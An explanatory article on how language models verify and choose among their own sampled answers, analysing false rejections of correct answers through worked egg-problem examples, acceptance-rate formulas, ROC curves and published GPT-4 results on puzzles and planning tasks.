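# False rejection of correct answers when a language model checks and chooses among its own samples

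## How does a model choose among its own answers?

Self-verification means prompting a language model to judge whether an answer it wrote is correct. It matters most when the model has written several answers to one question, because the verdicts can then determine which answer the user gets. The model can mistakenly accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and the second error is called a false rejection. A false rejection may discard the only correct answer the model produced, or it may have no effect on which answer the user gets, depending on how the surrounding procedure uses the verdict.

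### Several answers from one model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same question should give the same answer each time. Above 0 it draws at random according to the probabilities, which a higher temperature makes more even. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 88% and 12% at temperature 0.7, a common choice. A worked solution contains many such draws, and one different word early on can change the arithmetic that follows. Each complete answer drawn this way is a candidate.

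In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used the variety among a model's samples by generating 40 worked solutions per question and returning the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They called this majority voting method self-consistency. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

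A majority vote involves no checking. It works when correct solutions agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model that is right only 30% of the time can still get the correct answer by voting, provided that its wrong answers are scattered over many values. If one wrong answer is more common than the correct one, the vote returns that wrong answer, and drawing more samples only makes that result more certain. The reason to add a check is that a good verifier can pick out a correct but rare answer that voting misses, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes.

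### Four ways to use a check

The following question is adapted from Wang and colleagues' example. A woman's hens lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn in a day? She sells 9 eggs, so the answer is $18. Suppose a model writes five candidate answers, A to E in that order, then scores each from 0 to 10 and accepts any that scores at least 5. The answers and scores are invented for illustration.

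| Candidate | Final answer | Correct? | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $18 | yes | 4 | reject |
| B | $26 (forgets the baking) | no | 6 | accept |
| C | $18 | yes | 9 | accept |
| D | $32 (sells every egg) | no | 2 | reject |
| E | $18 | yes | 7 | accept |

A majority vote returns $18, with three votes of five. The schemes below all use the check, and they do not all agree.

A model can **resample until it accepts an answer**. Here it writes A and rejects it, then writes B, accepts it and returns $26. Without the false rejection of A, the user would have got $18. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran this scheme with a limit of ten attempts and kept the last attempt if the verifier accepted none. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a version that draws all the candidates first and returns a random accepted one; if none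 is accepted, the question counts as a failure. With B, C and E accepted, the chance of returning $18 is two in three, and it would have been three in four if A had been accepted too. Taking the first accepted candidate from a randomly ordered batch gives the same odds, so the two versions differ mainly in how much computation they use and in what happens when no candidate is accepted.

**Filter, then vote.** The check removes A and D, and $18 wins the vote among B, C and E by two to one. The false rejection of A removed one vote for the correct answer but didn't change the result. A second false rejection, such as that of C, would have produced a tie. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues report that a closely related scheme, which combines majority voting with scores from a lightweight separate verifier, can match or beat verifiers that write out their reasoning, for the same amount of computation.

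**Returning the highest-scoring candidate** is what "best-of-N" usually means. In the example, this method returns candidate C, which scored 9. It doesn't use the cut-off at 5, so calling A "rejected" has no effect, and A's low score does no harm as long as another correct candidate scores highest. The method fails when a wrong candidate outscores every correct one.

The score can be a number the model gives when asked, or the count of yeses when it is asked a yes-or-no question several times. Bhatt (2024), in *Self-Verification Prompting*, describes a less direct method. It hides one number in the question, supplies the candidate answer, and asks the model to work backwards to the hidden number. If the woman earned $18, she sold 9 eggs, and adding the 7 she used gives 16, which matches the hidden number. If she earned $26, she sold 13, which gives 20 and does not match. The model repeats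 each backward question, five times for instance, and the method chooses the candidate with the most matches.

A score that takes less computation is the probability that the model assigned to its text while writing it. Wang and colleagues weighted the votes by that probability, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. The model had assigned similar probabilities to its correct and incorrect solutions.

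When **choosing jointly**, the model sees all five candidates in one prompt and names the one to return. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known version in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. They ask the model for the most *consistent* response, reasoning that agreement among answers is easier to judge than correctness. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) adapts their prompt to read "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus." With eight candidates from Google's PaLM 2-L, Chen and colleagues' method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary majority vote. Shuffling the candidates barely changed the score. Using sixteen candidates instead of eight lowered it, which Chen and colleagues attribute to long prompts and imperfect counting.

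So this prompt mostly imitates a vote. Asking for the *best* or the *correct* candidate is a different task, so results for one do not carry over to the other. Joint choice also gives no separate verdict on each candidate, so an experimenter can see that the model passed over a correct answer but cannot tell whether it judged that answer wrong or ranked another answer higher.

### What a check can get right and wrong

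Sorting the five egg answers by truth and verdict gives four outcomes.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 2 (C, E) | 1 (A), false rejection | 3 |
| Wrong candidates | 1 (B), false acceptance | 1 (D) | 2 |

The false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that the check rejects, here one in three. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, here one in two. Because the two rates have different denominators, a check can make more false rejections than false acceptances even when its false acceptance rate is higher, if most candidates are correct. Suppose instead that 90 of 100 candidates are correct, and the check rejects 10% of the correct ones and accepts 50% of the wrong ones. It then makes nine false rejections and five false acceptances.

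Both rates depend on the threshold, which is the amount of evidence required for the checker to accept an answer. In the egg example, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 leaves only C and E accepted, which are two of the three correct candidates. At 3, the check accepts all three correct candidates and one wrong one, B. At 0, it accepts everything. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the share of wrong candidates accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of correct candidates accepted on the vertical axis as the threshold varies. A stricter threshold moves the checker down and to the left along its curve, so it can never reduce false rejections.

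Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct candidates from wrong ones, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the egg example, the correct candidate scores higher in five of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate (A against B is the exception), so the area is 5/6. Guessing would give 1/2. Subtracting 2 from every score while keeping the cut-off at 5 makes the check stricter, so it now rejects B, but the area is still 5/6 and C still has the highest score.

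Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a single question, the accuracy of resampling until the verifier accepts an answer, or of returning the highest-scoring answer, depends only on how often the model answers correctly and the shape of the verifier's ROC curve. A prompt that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" gives one point on that curve. If a new wording produces more false rejections, one also needs the false acceptance rate to determine whether the verifier is applying a stricter threshold or has become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

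Papers use different names for the rejection of a correct answer. In most work on verifiers, "positive" means that the verifier accepted the answer, so a rejected correct answer is a false negative. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) defines all four outcomes this way, and Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) use the term in the same sense in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. But Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction*, call the same error a false positive because they treat finding a mistake as the positive result, as a doctor does with a disease. Stechly and colleagues report high false negative rates and Liu and colleagues report high false positive rates, so a reader could easily think that the two papers disagree, when both are reporting correct answers that the model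 judged to be wrong.

### Coverage and selected accuracy

A model can choose a correct answer only if at least one of its samples is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves; other papers call this pass@k, for k samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. The average solve rate is a poor guide to coverage because problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. Ten samples would cover 96% of the problems if all were equally hard, but the measured solve rates give 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

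Selected accuracy is the fraction of problems for which the returned candidate is correct. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call it the success rate and point out that it cannot exceed coverage. They call the difference between coverage and the success rate the generation-verification gap, a phrase that other papers use for other quantities. On MATH, for example, Iyengar shows that repeated sampling raises the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 98%, while the accuracy of a majority vote over the same samples stays near 43%.

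When a model uses a check to choose among its answers, false rejection can account for some of such a shortfall, but only on covered questions, where at least one candidate is correct.

### Choosing and rewriting

All the schemes above leave the candidates unchanged, whereas in self-correction the model reviews its answer and then writes a new one. Much of the evidence on how models judge their own work comes from self-correction experiments, and applying it to selection requires some care.

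Stechly and colleagues ran a loop in which GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate prompt. If GPT-4 accepted the solution, the loop stopped. Otherwise, its critique and the history of earlier attempts went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. One task was graph colouring, which means giving each point of a network a colour so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 solved 16% of these problems with a single answer and 2% with the loop. When an error-free external program supplied the verdicts and critiques instead, accuracy was 34% to 38%, depending on how detailed the feedback was. Accuracy was 40% when the same program gave only verdicts and GPT-4 answered the original prompt afresh up to 15 times.

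That last condition involves only selection, and it did as well as the loops with feedback. Both procedures seem to depend mostly on the model's judgment of whether an answer is correct, which is the best reason to use self-correction studies as evidence about selection. If a model wrongly rejects its own answer before rewriting it, a similar prompt may well lead it to reject a correct answer when choosing among finished candidates.

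The fall from 16% to 2% is harder to apply to selection. Stechly and colleagues found errors in GPT-4's critiques as well as its verdicts, and a misleading critique can steer later attempts away from the correct answer. Their main comparison did not test GPT-4's own verdicts with fresh sampling and no critiques, so it can't show how much of the fall came from false rejections alone. A false rejection also does less harm in selection, because the other candidates remain and another correct one may be chosen. However, rewriting can produce a correct answer where there was none before, which selection cannot do.

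Asking a model again can suggest that its previous answer was wrong. Li, Yang and Ettinger avoided this in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) by sampling several responses and asking the model to reflect on them together, a method between choosing an answer and rewriting one. Reflection made the model less likely to give the majority answer, which sometimes lowered its accuracy.

The measurements also differ. Liu and colleagues describe their false positive rate as the share of correct first answers that the model wrongly identifies as mistaken, but they tabulate correct answers that became incorrect after reflection. That figure would leave out a correct answer that the model doubted and then reached again, and would include one that the model approved but wrote incorrectly the second time.

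## When does rejecting correct answers make the final choice worse?

A false rejection never helps by itself, because accepting the candidate would have returned a correct answer, and now the result depends on another attempt. But a stricter check usually rejects more wrong candidates as well as more correct ones, so it can still improve the final choice. Whether it does depends on how much each rejection rate rises, how many attempts the model gets, and what it returns if none of them passes.

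### Unlimited attempts

The scheme that resamples until the check accepts an answer is the easiest to analyse. Take one question. Let *p* be the chance that a sample is correct, *t* the share of correct samples that the check accepts, and *f* the share of wrong samples that it accepts. The false rejection rate is then 1 − *t*. The check accepts a sample with probability

*a* = *pt* + (1 − *p*) *f*

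where the first term covers correct samples and the second covers wrong ones. If the samples are independent and there is no limit on attempts, the model returns a random accepted sample, which is correct with probability *pt*/*a*. This is the check's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct. The same result is simpler as odds:

odds of a correct answer = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*

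So the check affects accuracy only through the ratio *t*/*f*. If a new prompt halves both acceptance rates, the model may reject many more correct answers, but accuracy stays the same.

Suppose that 40% of the model's samples are correct. A lenient check accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, while a strict check accepts 50% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The strict check rejects five times as many correct answers, but the model returns a correct answer 76.9% of the time with it, compared with 54.5% with the lenient check. This is because *t*/*f*, the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, is 5 for the strict check and 1.8 for the lenient one. If a check accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy stays at 40%. If it accepts 20% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, accuracy falls to 30.8%, which is worse than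 using the model's first answer.

False rejections don't reduce accuracy in the special case where *f* is zero, because every accepted answer is then correct. They only use up attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) called false rejections "less of a problem" when discussing programs that check formal proofs, which never accept an invalid proof. A language model checking its own work does accept wrong answers, so the argument doesn't apply.

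The main result of Stroebl and colleagues is about the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. They checked programs with the standard tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, and then ran more thorough tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, limits what resampling can achieve. If a strong model's first answer is correct more often than a weak model's accepted answers are, the weak model can't catch up however many samples it draws. Several weaker models could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

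Lowering either error rate can raise this limit. In the example, removing every false rejection from the strict check would raise accuracy from 76.9% to 87.0%, and so would halving its false acceptance rate from 10% to 5%. Because *t* can't exceed 1, a check that already accepts half of the correct answers can at most double *t*/*f* by accepting more of them. Lowering *f* toward 0 can increase the ratio without bound.

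Iyengar measured a case in which reducing false rejections did not improve the final choice. Eight language models judged answers to competition problems from MATH-500. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, removing about a third of the false rejections. It also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger proportional increase. The accuracy of the selected answers changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of candidates.

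On an ROC curve, *t*/*f* is the slope of the line from the origin to the check's operating point. Dorner and colleagues proved that a stricter threshold improves the accuracy of resampling if the curve is strictly concave, meaning it keeps getting flatter from left to right. The slope of the curve at the origin then sets the highest accuracy that any threshold can reach. If the curve is a straight line near the origin, a stricter threshold removes correct and wrong answers in the same proportion, so it rejects more correct answers without improving accuracy. In one of their experiments, Llama-3.2-3B checked its own answers to a GSM8K question, and its ROC curve was not concave everywhere. Where a curve gets steeper from left to right, a stricter threshold can lower accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

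### A limited number of attempts

Now suppose that the model gets *n* attempts and keeps the last one if the check accepts none. It can return a correct answer because the check accepted it, or because the last attempt was correct although the check rejected it. Adding the two probabilities gives

accuracy = (*pt*/*a*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ) + (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *p* (1 − *t*)

The verdict on the last attempt makes no difference, since the model returns that attempt either way. Only the first *n* − 1 verdicts matter, and the formula can be rearranged to show this:

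accuracy = *p* + (*pt*/*a* − *p*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹)

The first bracket is the improvement that unlimited attempts would bring. The second is the probability that the check accepts one of the first *n* − 1 attempts. If a check rejects many answers, the first bracket can be large while the second is small.

With two attempts the formula reduces to *p* (1 + (1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)), so the check affects the result only through the difference between the two acceptance rates. That difference is 40 percentage points for both the lenient and strict checks, so both give 49.6%. The table shows results for more attempts when 40% of samples are correct.

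| Check | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | 2 attempts | 3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 50% | 49.6% | 52.9% | 54.4% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Strict | 50% | 10% | 49.6% | 56.7% | 65.9% | 74.5% | 76.9% |
| Intermediate | 60% | 30% | 47.2% | 51.4% | 55.2% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Misleading | 20% | 30% | 37.6% | 35.8% | 33.5% | 31.4% | 30.8% |

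The same increase in false rejections can lower or raise accuracy depending on how many attempts the model is allowed, which is set separately from the prompt. If a new prompt moves a model from the lenient check to the intermediate one, false rejections rise from 10% to 40%. This lowers accuracy when the limit is four attempts or fewer and raises it when the limit is five or more. The intermediate check is also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones than a coin toss between the lenient and strict checks, which would accept the same 30% of wrong answers but 70% of correct ones instead of 60%.

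Checks with the same overall rejection rate can have opposite effects on the final choice. The strict and misleading checks each reject 74% of all samples, but with five attempts the strict check raises accuracy by 26 percentage points, while the misleading check lowers it by more than six.

When attempts are limited, rejecting more answers at random also lowers accuracy. Suppose that the strict check discards, at random, half of the answers it would have accepted, so that it accepts 25% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. With unlimited attempts, accuracy is still 76.9%. With five attempts it drops from 65.9% to 55.8%, and with two from 49.6% to 44.8%. The extra rejections don't help separate wrong answers from correct ones, and only make the model more likely to reach its last attempt.

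Rejections also increase computation. The average number of samples needed for an acceptance is 1/*a*, which is 1.5 for the lenient check and 3.8 for the strict one. Even with a limit of two attempts, where the checks tie on accuracy, the lenient check uses 1.34 samples on average and the strict one 1.74. If many questions share a fixed amount of computation, the extra samples leave less for other questions. In a simulation based on programming problems, Iyengar stopped work on each problem at its first accepted program and used the saved computation on unsolved problems. This raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 percentage points. Iyengar attributes the small size of the gain partly to the many problems that none of the models ever solved.

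Measurements with few attempts can't show which check will do better with many. Dorner and colleagues proved a general version of this. They varied the threshold and let it determine the number of attempts, so a small amount of computation means a lenient check. If the accuracy achieved with a verifier is known only up to some average number of samples, it could usually either stop improving or eventually become perfect. In their experiments, Qwen3-1.7B answered GSM8K questions, and two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, scored the answers. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy at low computation and differed only at higher computation.

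False rejections do less harm when filtering is followed by a vote than when resampling is used. With enough candidates, the correct answer wins the vote if its accepted share, *pt*, exceeds that of every wrong answer. Suppose 40% of samples are correct and 25% give the most common wrong answer. Even with the misleading check, accepted samples with the correct answer make up 8% of all samples and those with that wrong answer make up 7.5%, so the vote still returns the correct one. This assumes that the check accepts every wrong answer at the same rate. If it accepts the most common one more often, as a model that often makes the same mistake may well do, the wrong answer can win.

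### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues used the unlimited case to define a measure called verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers. In the example above, it is +14.5 percentage points for the lenient check, +36.9 for the strict one and −9.2 for the misleading one. Experimenters can estimate it from just one round of checking on answers they know to be correct or incorrect.

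One experiment tested whether verifier gain predicts real improvements. Twelve models, the three smallest from each of four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1), each checked the answers of all twelve, which made 144 pairs of solver and checker. On nine sets of questions, ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science, the solver generated answers until the checker accepted one, for up to ten attempts. If the checker accepted none, the last answer was used. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was much stronger with ten attempts than with three.

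The formula for limited attempts explains why. If the model keeps its last attempt when the check accepts none of the earlier ones, the expected improvement equals verifier gain multiplied by the probability that the check accepts an earlier attempt. With three attempts, that probability is 88% for the lenient check and 45% for the strict one, so verifier gain exaggerates the advantage of strictness. With ten attempts, the probabilities are almost 100% and 93%, and the exaggeration nearly disappears.

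The experiment supports using verifier gain to rank pairs of models that have plenty of attempts. It is weaker evidence about the size of the improvement on a particular task, because each of the 144 points is an average over all nine sets of questions. Also, only 12 of the pairs have a model checking its own answers, the setting where Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains.

### When no attempt passes

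When the check rejects every attempt, the system can return nothing instead of keeping the last one. Iyengar does this, as do Stroebl and colleagues, and Dorner and colleagues did it when they ran whole question sets with a limit of 25 samples. If returning nothing counts as a failure, the second term of the formula disappears and false rejections do much more harm. With two attempts, the lenient check gives 48.2% and the strict one 34.8%, which is below the 40% that the model achieves without any check. The strict check matches the lenient one at four attempts and is ahead at five, with 59.9% against 54.3%.

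When a model makes only one attempt, rejecting a correct answer makes the result worse only if the system then withholds that answer. Iyengar examined patches that a coding agent had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, together with scores from a language-model verifier. With one patch per issue, accepting only those that scored at least 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, which implies that the verifier rejected about 23% of the correct patches. If the agent had submitted the rejected patches anyway, the share would have stayed at 32.5%.

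The best threshold in that experiment changed with the number of patches. Iyengar's method, which chooses a setting from a small sample of labelled cases, used no check for one patch, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. A fixed threshold of 0.5 was on average 2.6 percentage points worse than the best choice in hindsight, and using no verifier was 3.6 points worse.

Iyengar also gives an approximation for small numbers of attempts. If wrong acceptances are rare, the success rate is close to what a perfect check would give if each sample were correct with probability *tp* instead of *p*. For example, if 10% of samples are correct, a model with a perfect check needs seven samples to have an even chance of finding a correct answer. If the check rejects half of the correct answers, the model needs fourteen.

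When every sample fails the check, returning a rejected answer instead of nothing helps more with the strict check, where 27% of rejected samples are correct, than with the lenient one, where 12% are. If the samples are independent, the last attempt is as likely to be correct as any other rejected one. A majority vote over the rejected samples might do better, since a correct answer with a 27% share can still be the most common if the wrong samples are spread across many different answers.

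Returning nothing may still be the right choice if a wrong answer does damage. With two attempts and no fallback answer, the strict check returns a correct answer 34.8% of the time and a wrong one 10.4% of the time, compared with 48.2% and 40.2% for the lenient check. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as −1, the strict check averages 0.24 per question and the lenient check 0.08. The lenient check is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 45% as much harm as a correct one does good.

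Stroebl and colleagues studied penalties for wrong answers on HumanEval, with 200 samples per task and a reward of zero when no program passed. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. This is because easy tasks tend to pass early, leaving mostly hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

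That reasoning relies on a check that doesn't reject correct answers. In their simplified model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The language model solves 87% of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones at each attempt, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A single rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. If the tests also rejected half of the correct programs, that probability would rise only to 49%. A system that treats repeated rejections as a sign of difficulty would then give up on many tasks that the language model can solve.

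### False rejections concentrated on particular questions

The analysis so far covers a single question or assumes that the acceptance rates are the same for all questions. But the same average rejection rate can arise in very different ways. The strict check might reject half of the correct answers to every question. Or it might accept every correct answer to half of the questions and none to the other half, perhaps because the model has misread those questions and so rejects each correct answer for the same reason. Suppose that 40% of samples are correct on every question and the check always accepts 10% of the wrong ones. When the model keeps its last attempt, the results are as follows.

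| False rejections | 2 attempts | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over questions | 49.6% | 65.9% | 74.5% | 76.9% |
| Concentrated on half of them | 49.6% | 57.1% | 54.8% | 43.5% |

With two attempts, the distribution makes no difference. After that, accuracy in the concentrated case rises briefly and then declines. On the questions where the check rejects every correct answer, it can accept only wrong ones, and each further attempt gives it another chance to accept one. More sampling, the usual remedy for false rejections, therefore lowers accuracy on these questions, from 40% with one attempt to 31% with five and eventually to zero. If the check also rejected every wrong answer to them, the model would always fall back on its last attempt and accuracy would stay at 40%.

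This also means that verifier gain can overstate the improvement from resampling. If an experimenter pools the verdicts from all the questions, precision is 76.9% in both cases, because questions with more acceptances contribute more to the pooled figure. Resampling returns one answer per question, so each question counts equally, and the true limit in the concentrated case is 43.5%. The pooled verdicts give a verifier gain of +36.9 percentage points, but unlimited resampling would improve accuracy by only 3.5 points.

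Real verifiers' acceptance rates vary between questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar predicted how much the majority of nine verdicts would improve on a single verdict. With 64 candidates per question, the predicted improvement was 10.0 percentage points using average acceptance rates and 4.6 using each question's own rates. The measured improvement was 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier was more lenient with easy issues. Without accounting for this, Iyengar's method wrongly chose the strictest threshold for 16 patches. A strict threshold looks better when its false rejections are assumed to be spread evenly across issues.

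These experiments show that acceptance rates differ, but not that a check rejects every correct answer to a question. Stroebl and colleagues mention that possibility and consider it unclear whether it occurs in practice. Their data can't show whether it does, because they studied a check without false rejections. They removed 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some programs failed the standard tests but passed the more thorough ones. Keeping these tasks made no significant difference to their results, but those results are about wrong programs that pass the standard tests. Brown and colleagues also warn that software tests can reject correct programs as well as accept faulty ones.

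The theoretical work also considers one question at a time. Dorner and colleagues leave open how differences between questions would change their results. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* adds the generator's coverage to their analysis to work out how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one. Iyengar's formula allows the rates to differ between questions, but it assumes that the candidates for each question are independent. Samples from one model often repeat the same solution with small changes in wording, and a check that rejects one version will probably reject the others. Ten near-identical correct answers may therefore protect against a false rejection little better than one.

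## How often do models reject correct answers, and through what mistakes?

Measured false rejection rates range from a few percent to nearly 100%. The judges in Iyengar's MATH-500 experiment rejected 6.9% of correct answers on average, while GPT-4 once rejected 96% of correct graph colourings. Model-based checkers tend to accept answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, so high false rejection rates are not typical. They do occur in some kinds of task, including planning, code review and proof checking.

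Who wrote the answers also matters. Researchers need many correct answers to count false rejections, and a model may not produce enough of them on hard problems, so researchers often construct them or take them from a benchmark. A model choosing among its own samples sees a different mixture of answers, so a published rate may not apply to selection, even for the same model and task.

### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

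Stechly and colleagues measured both the error rates of a check and the accuracy of a procedure that relied on it. They tested GPT-4-0613, a version from June 2023, so the rates may not reflect current models.

They gave the model 100 problems of each of four kinds. Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers and equals 24. Graph colouring is the task described earlier, in which linked points (vertices) must have different colours. In Blocksworld, the model plans a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Each move has preconditions. For example, the model may pick up a block only if its hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same logic but renames the actions and conditions, so that an action called "succumb" may require a condition called "pain".

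GPT-4 worked on each problem in the loop described earlier, with up to 15 rounds of answering, checking and retrying. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged a larger set of answers that an error-free program had marked as correct or incorrect.

| | One answer | Self-checking loop | 15 fresh samples, perfect check | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | *t*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
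| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 7.6 |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 95.8% (113 of 118) | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 0.65 |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 15.5% (24 of 155) | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 4.6 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 97.1% (100 of 103) | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 5.8 |

The last column divides the acceptance rate for correct answers by the rate for wrong ones. As the previous section showed, resampling with unlimited attempts helps if this ratio is above 1 and hurts if it is below 1.

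In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted correct colourings at about 0.65 times the rate at which it accepted wrong ones, which would make its approval evidence that a colouring was wrong. But this ratio is based on only five accepted correct colourings and 25 accepted wrong ones. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 1.65, so the verdicts may have carried no information about correctness.

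The false rejection rate in Mystery Blocksworld is almost the same, but the ratio there is about 5.8, and an accepted plan was much more likely to be correct than a rejected one. However, GPT-4 accepted only five of 500 plans, three correct and two wrong. If 4% of samples are correct, a check with these rates accepts roughly one sample in 170, so 15 attempts will usually end without an acceptance. The ratio is also very uncertain, with an interval from about 1 to 34.

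GPT-4's false rejection rate is 15% in one kind of Blocksworld and 97% in the other, although both have the same logic. Unfamiliar words were enough to raise the rate, so the length and complexity of the reasoning alone don't explain why GPT-4 rejected correct plans.

False rejections explain only part of the loop's low accuracy. Suppose GPT-4 had drawn fresh samples for each graph instead of reading its own criticism. With the rates in the table and a limit of 15 attempts, the formula in the previous section gives an accuracy of about 13% if all graphs are equally hard, and nearer 16% if some are easy and others nearly impossible. The loop's actual accuracy was 2%. Stechly and colleagues describe the system as rejecting most answers and then running out of rounds on "later, worse generations". The false rejections sent GPT-4 back to work on problems it had already solved, and its worse later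 attempts then caused most of the loss in accuracy.

Accuracy on Blocksworld improved because GPT-4's verdicts there were mostly right. It accepted most correct plans, so it usually kept a good first answer, and it rejected most wrong ones, which gave it another try. Its critiques can't have helped much. A correct critique of an impossible plan had to name the first move that could not be carried out and the precondition that failed, and GPT-4 did this for none of the 40 impossible plans of its own that it checked. When an error-free program replaced GPT-4 as the checker and reported only pass or fail, accuracy was 60%, just five points higher than with GPT-4's own verdicts and critiques. When the program also named the first error, accuracy rose to 87%.

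The other three comparisons involve small numbers of problems. The drop from 5% to 3% in Game of 24 is two puzzles out of 100, and the drop from 4% to 0% in Mystery Blocksworld is four. Only the drop in graph colouring, from 16 problems to two, is too large for chance to explain.

### Constructed answers and GPT-4's own

Stechly and colleagues constructed most of the correct answers behind these rates, rather than taking them from GPT-4. For each graph and each planning problem, they constructed one correct answer and three kinds of wrong answer, and added one answer that GPT-4 wrote. Constructed answers make up 100 of the 118 correct colourings, 100 of the 155 correct Blocksworld plans, 100 of the 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans and 1,000 of the 1,029 correct Game of 24 expressions.

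For the planning problems, the appendix gives separate counts for the two sources.

| | Correct plans rejected | Wrong plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, constructed | 22 of 100 | 32 of 300 |
| Blocksworld, GPT-4's own | 2 of 55 | 17 of 45 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, constructed | 97 of 100 | 2 of 300 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's own | 3 of 3 | 0 of 97 |

GPT-4 rejected 22% of the constructed correct Blocksworld plans but fewer than 4% of its own. It was also more than three times as likely to accept a wrong plan if it had written it. One possible reason is that the problems GPT-4 can solve are easier, and their solutions easier to check. Another is that whatever causes a model to make an error may also cause it to accept that error when checking. The counts don't show which explanation is right, but they show that the false rejection rate measured on constructed answers can be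 several times the rate for a model choosing among its own.

The ratio of acceptance rates also changes, from 7.3 for constructed Blocksworld plans to 2.6 for GPT-4's own. So although the check made far fewer false rejections on GPT-4's own plans, it would have been less useful for choosing among them.

In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted none of its own 100 plans. The ratio of 5.8 therefore comes entirely from constructed plans. The check was useless for selection because it treated all the candidates alike.

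The published counts of wrong Blocksworld plans accepted as correct don't agree. The main results list 64 false acceptances, the appendix breakdown adds up to 49, and the overall accuracy of 71.8% would require 117. The ratio for all Blocksworld plans is between about 2.5 and 6, depending on which count is used. The count of false rejections, 24 of 155, is the same in the main results and the breakdown.

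False rejections were probably not the main problem in Game of 24. GPT-4 judged 100 of its own expressions and was wrong about 29. The totals allow at most four false rejections among these 100, so at least 25 of the mistakes were wrong expressions that GPT-4 accepted. A loop with such a check often stops early on a wrong answer. The 10.4% false acceptance rate in the table understates how often GPT-4 accepted its own wrong expressions, because 4,000 of the 4,100 expressions were constructed and GPT-4 recognised the wrong ones among those more easily.

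### Mistakes made while checking

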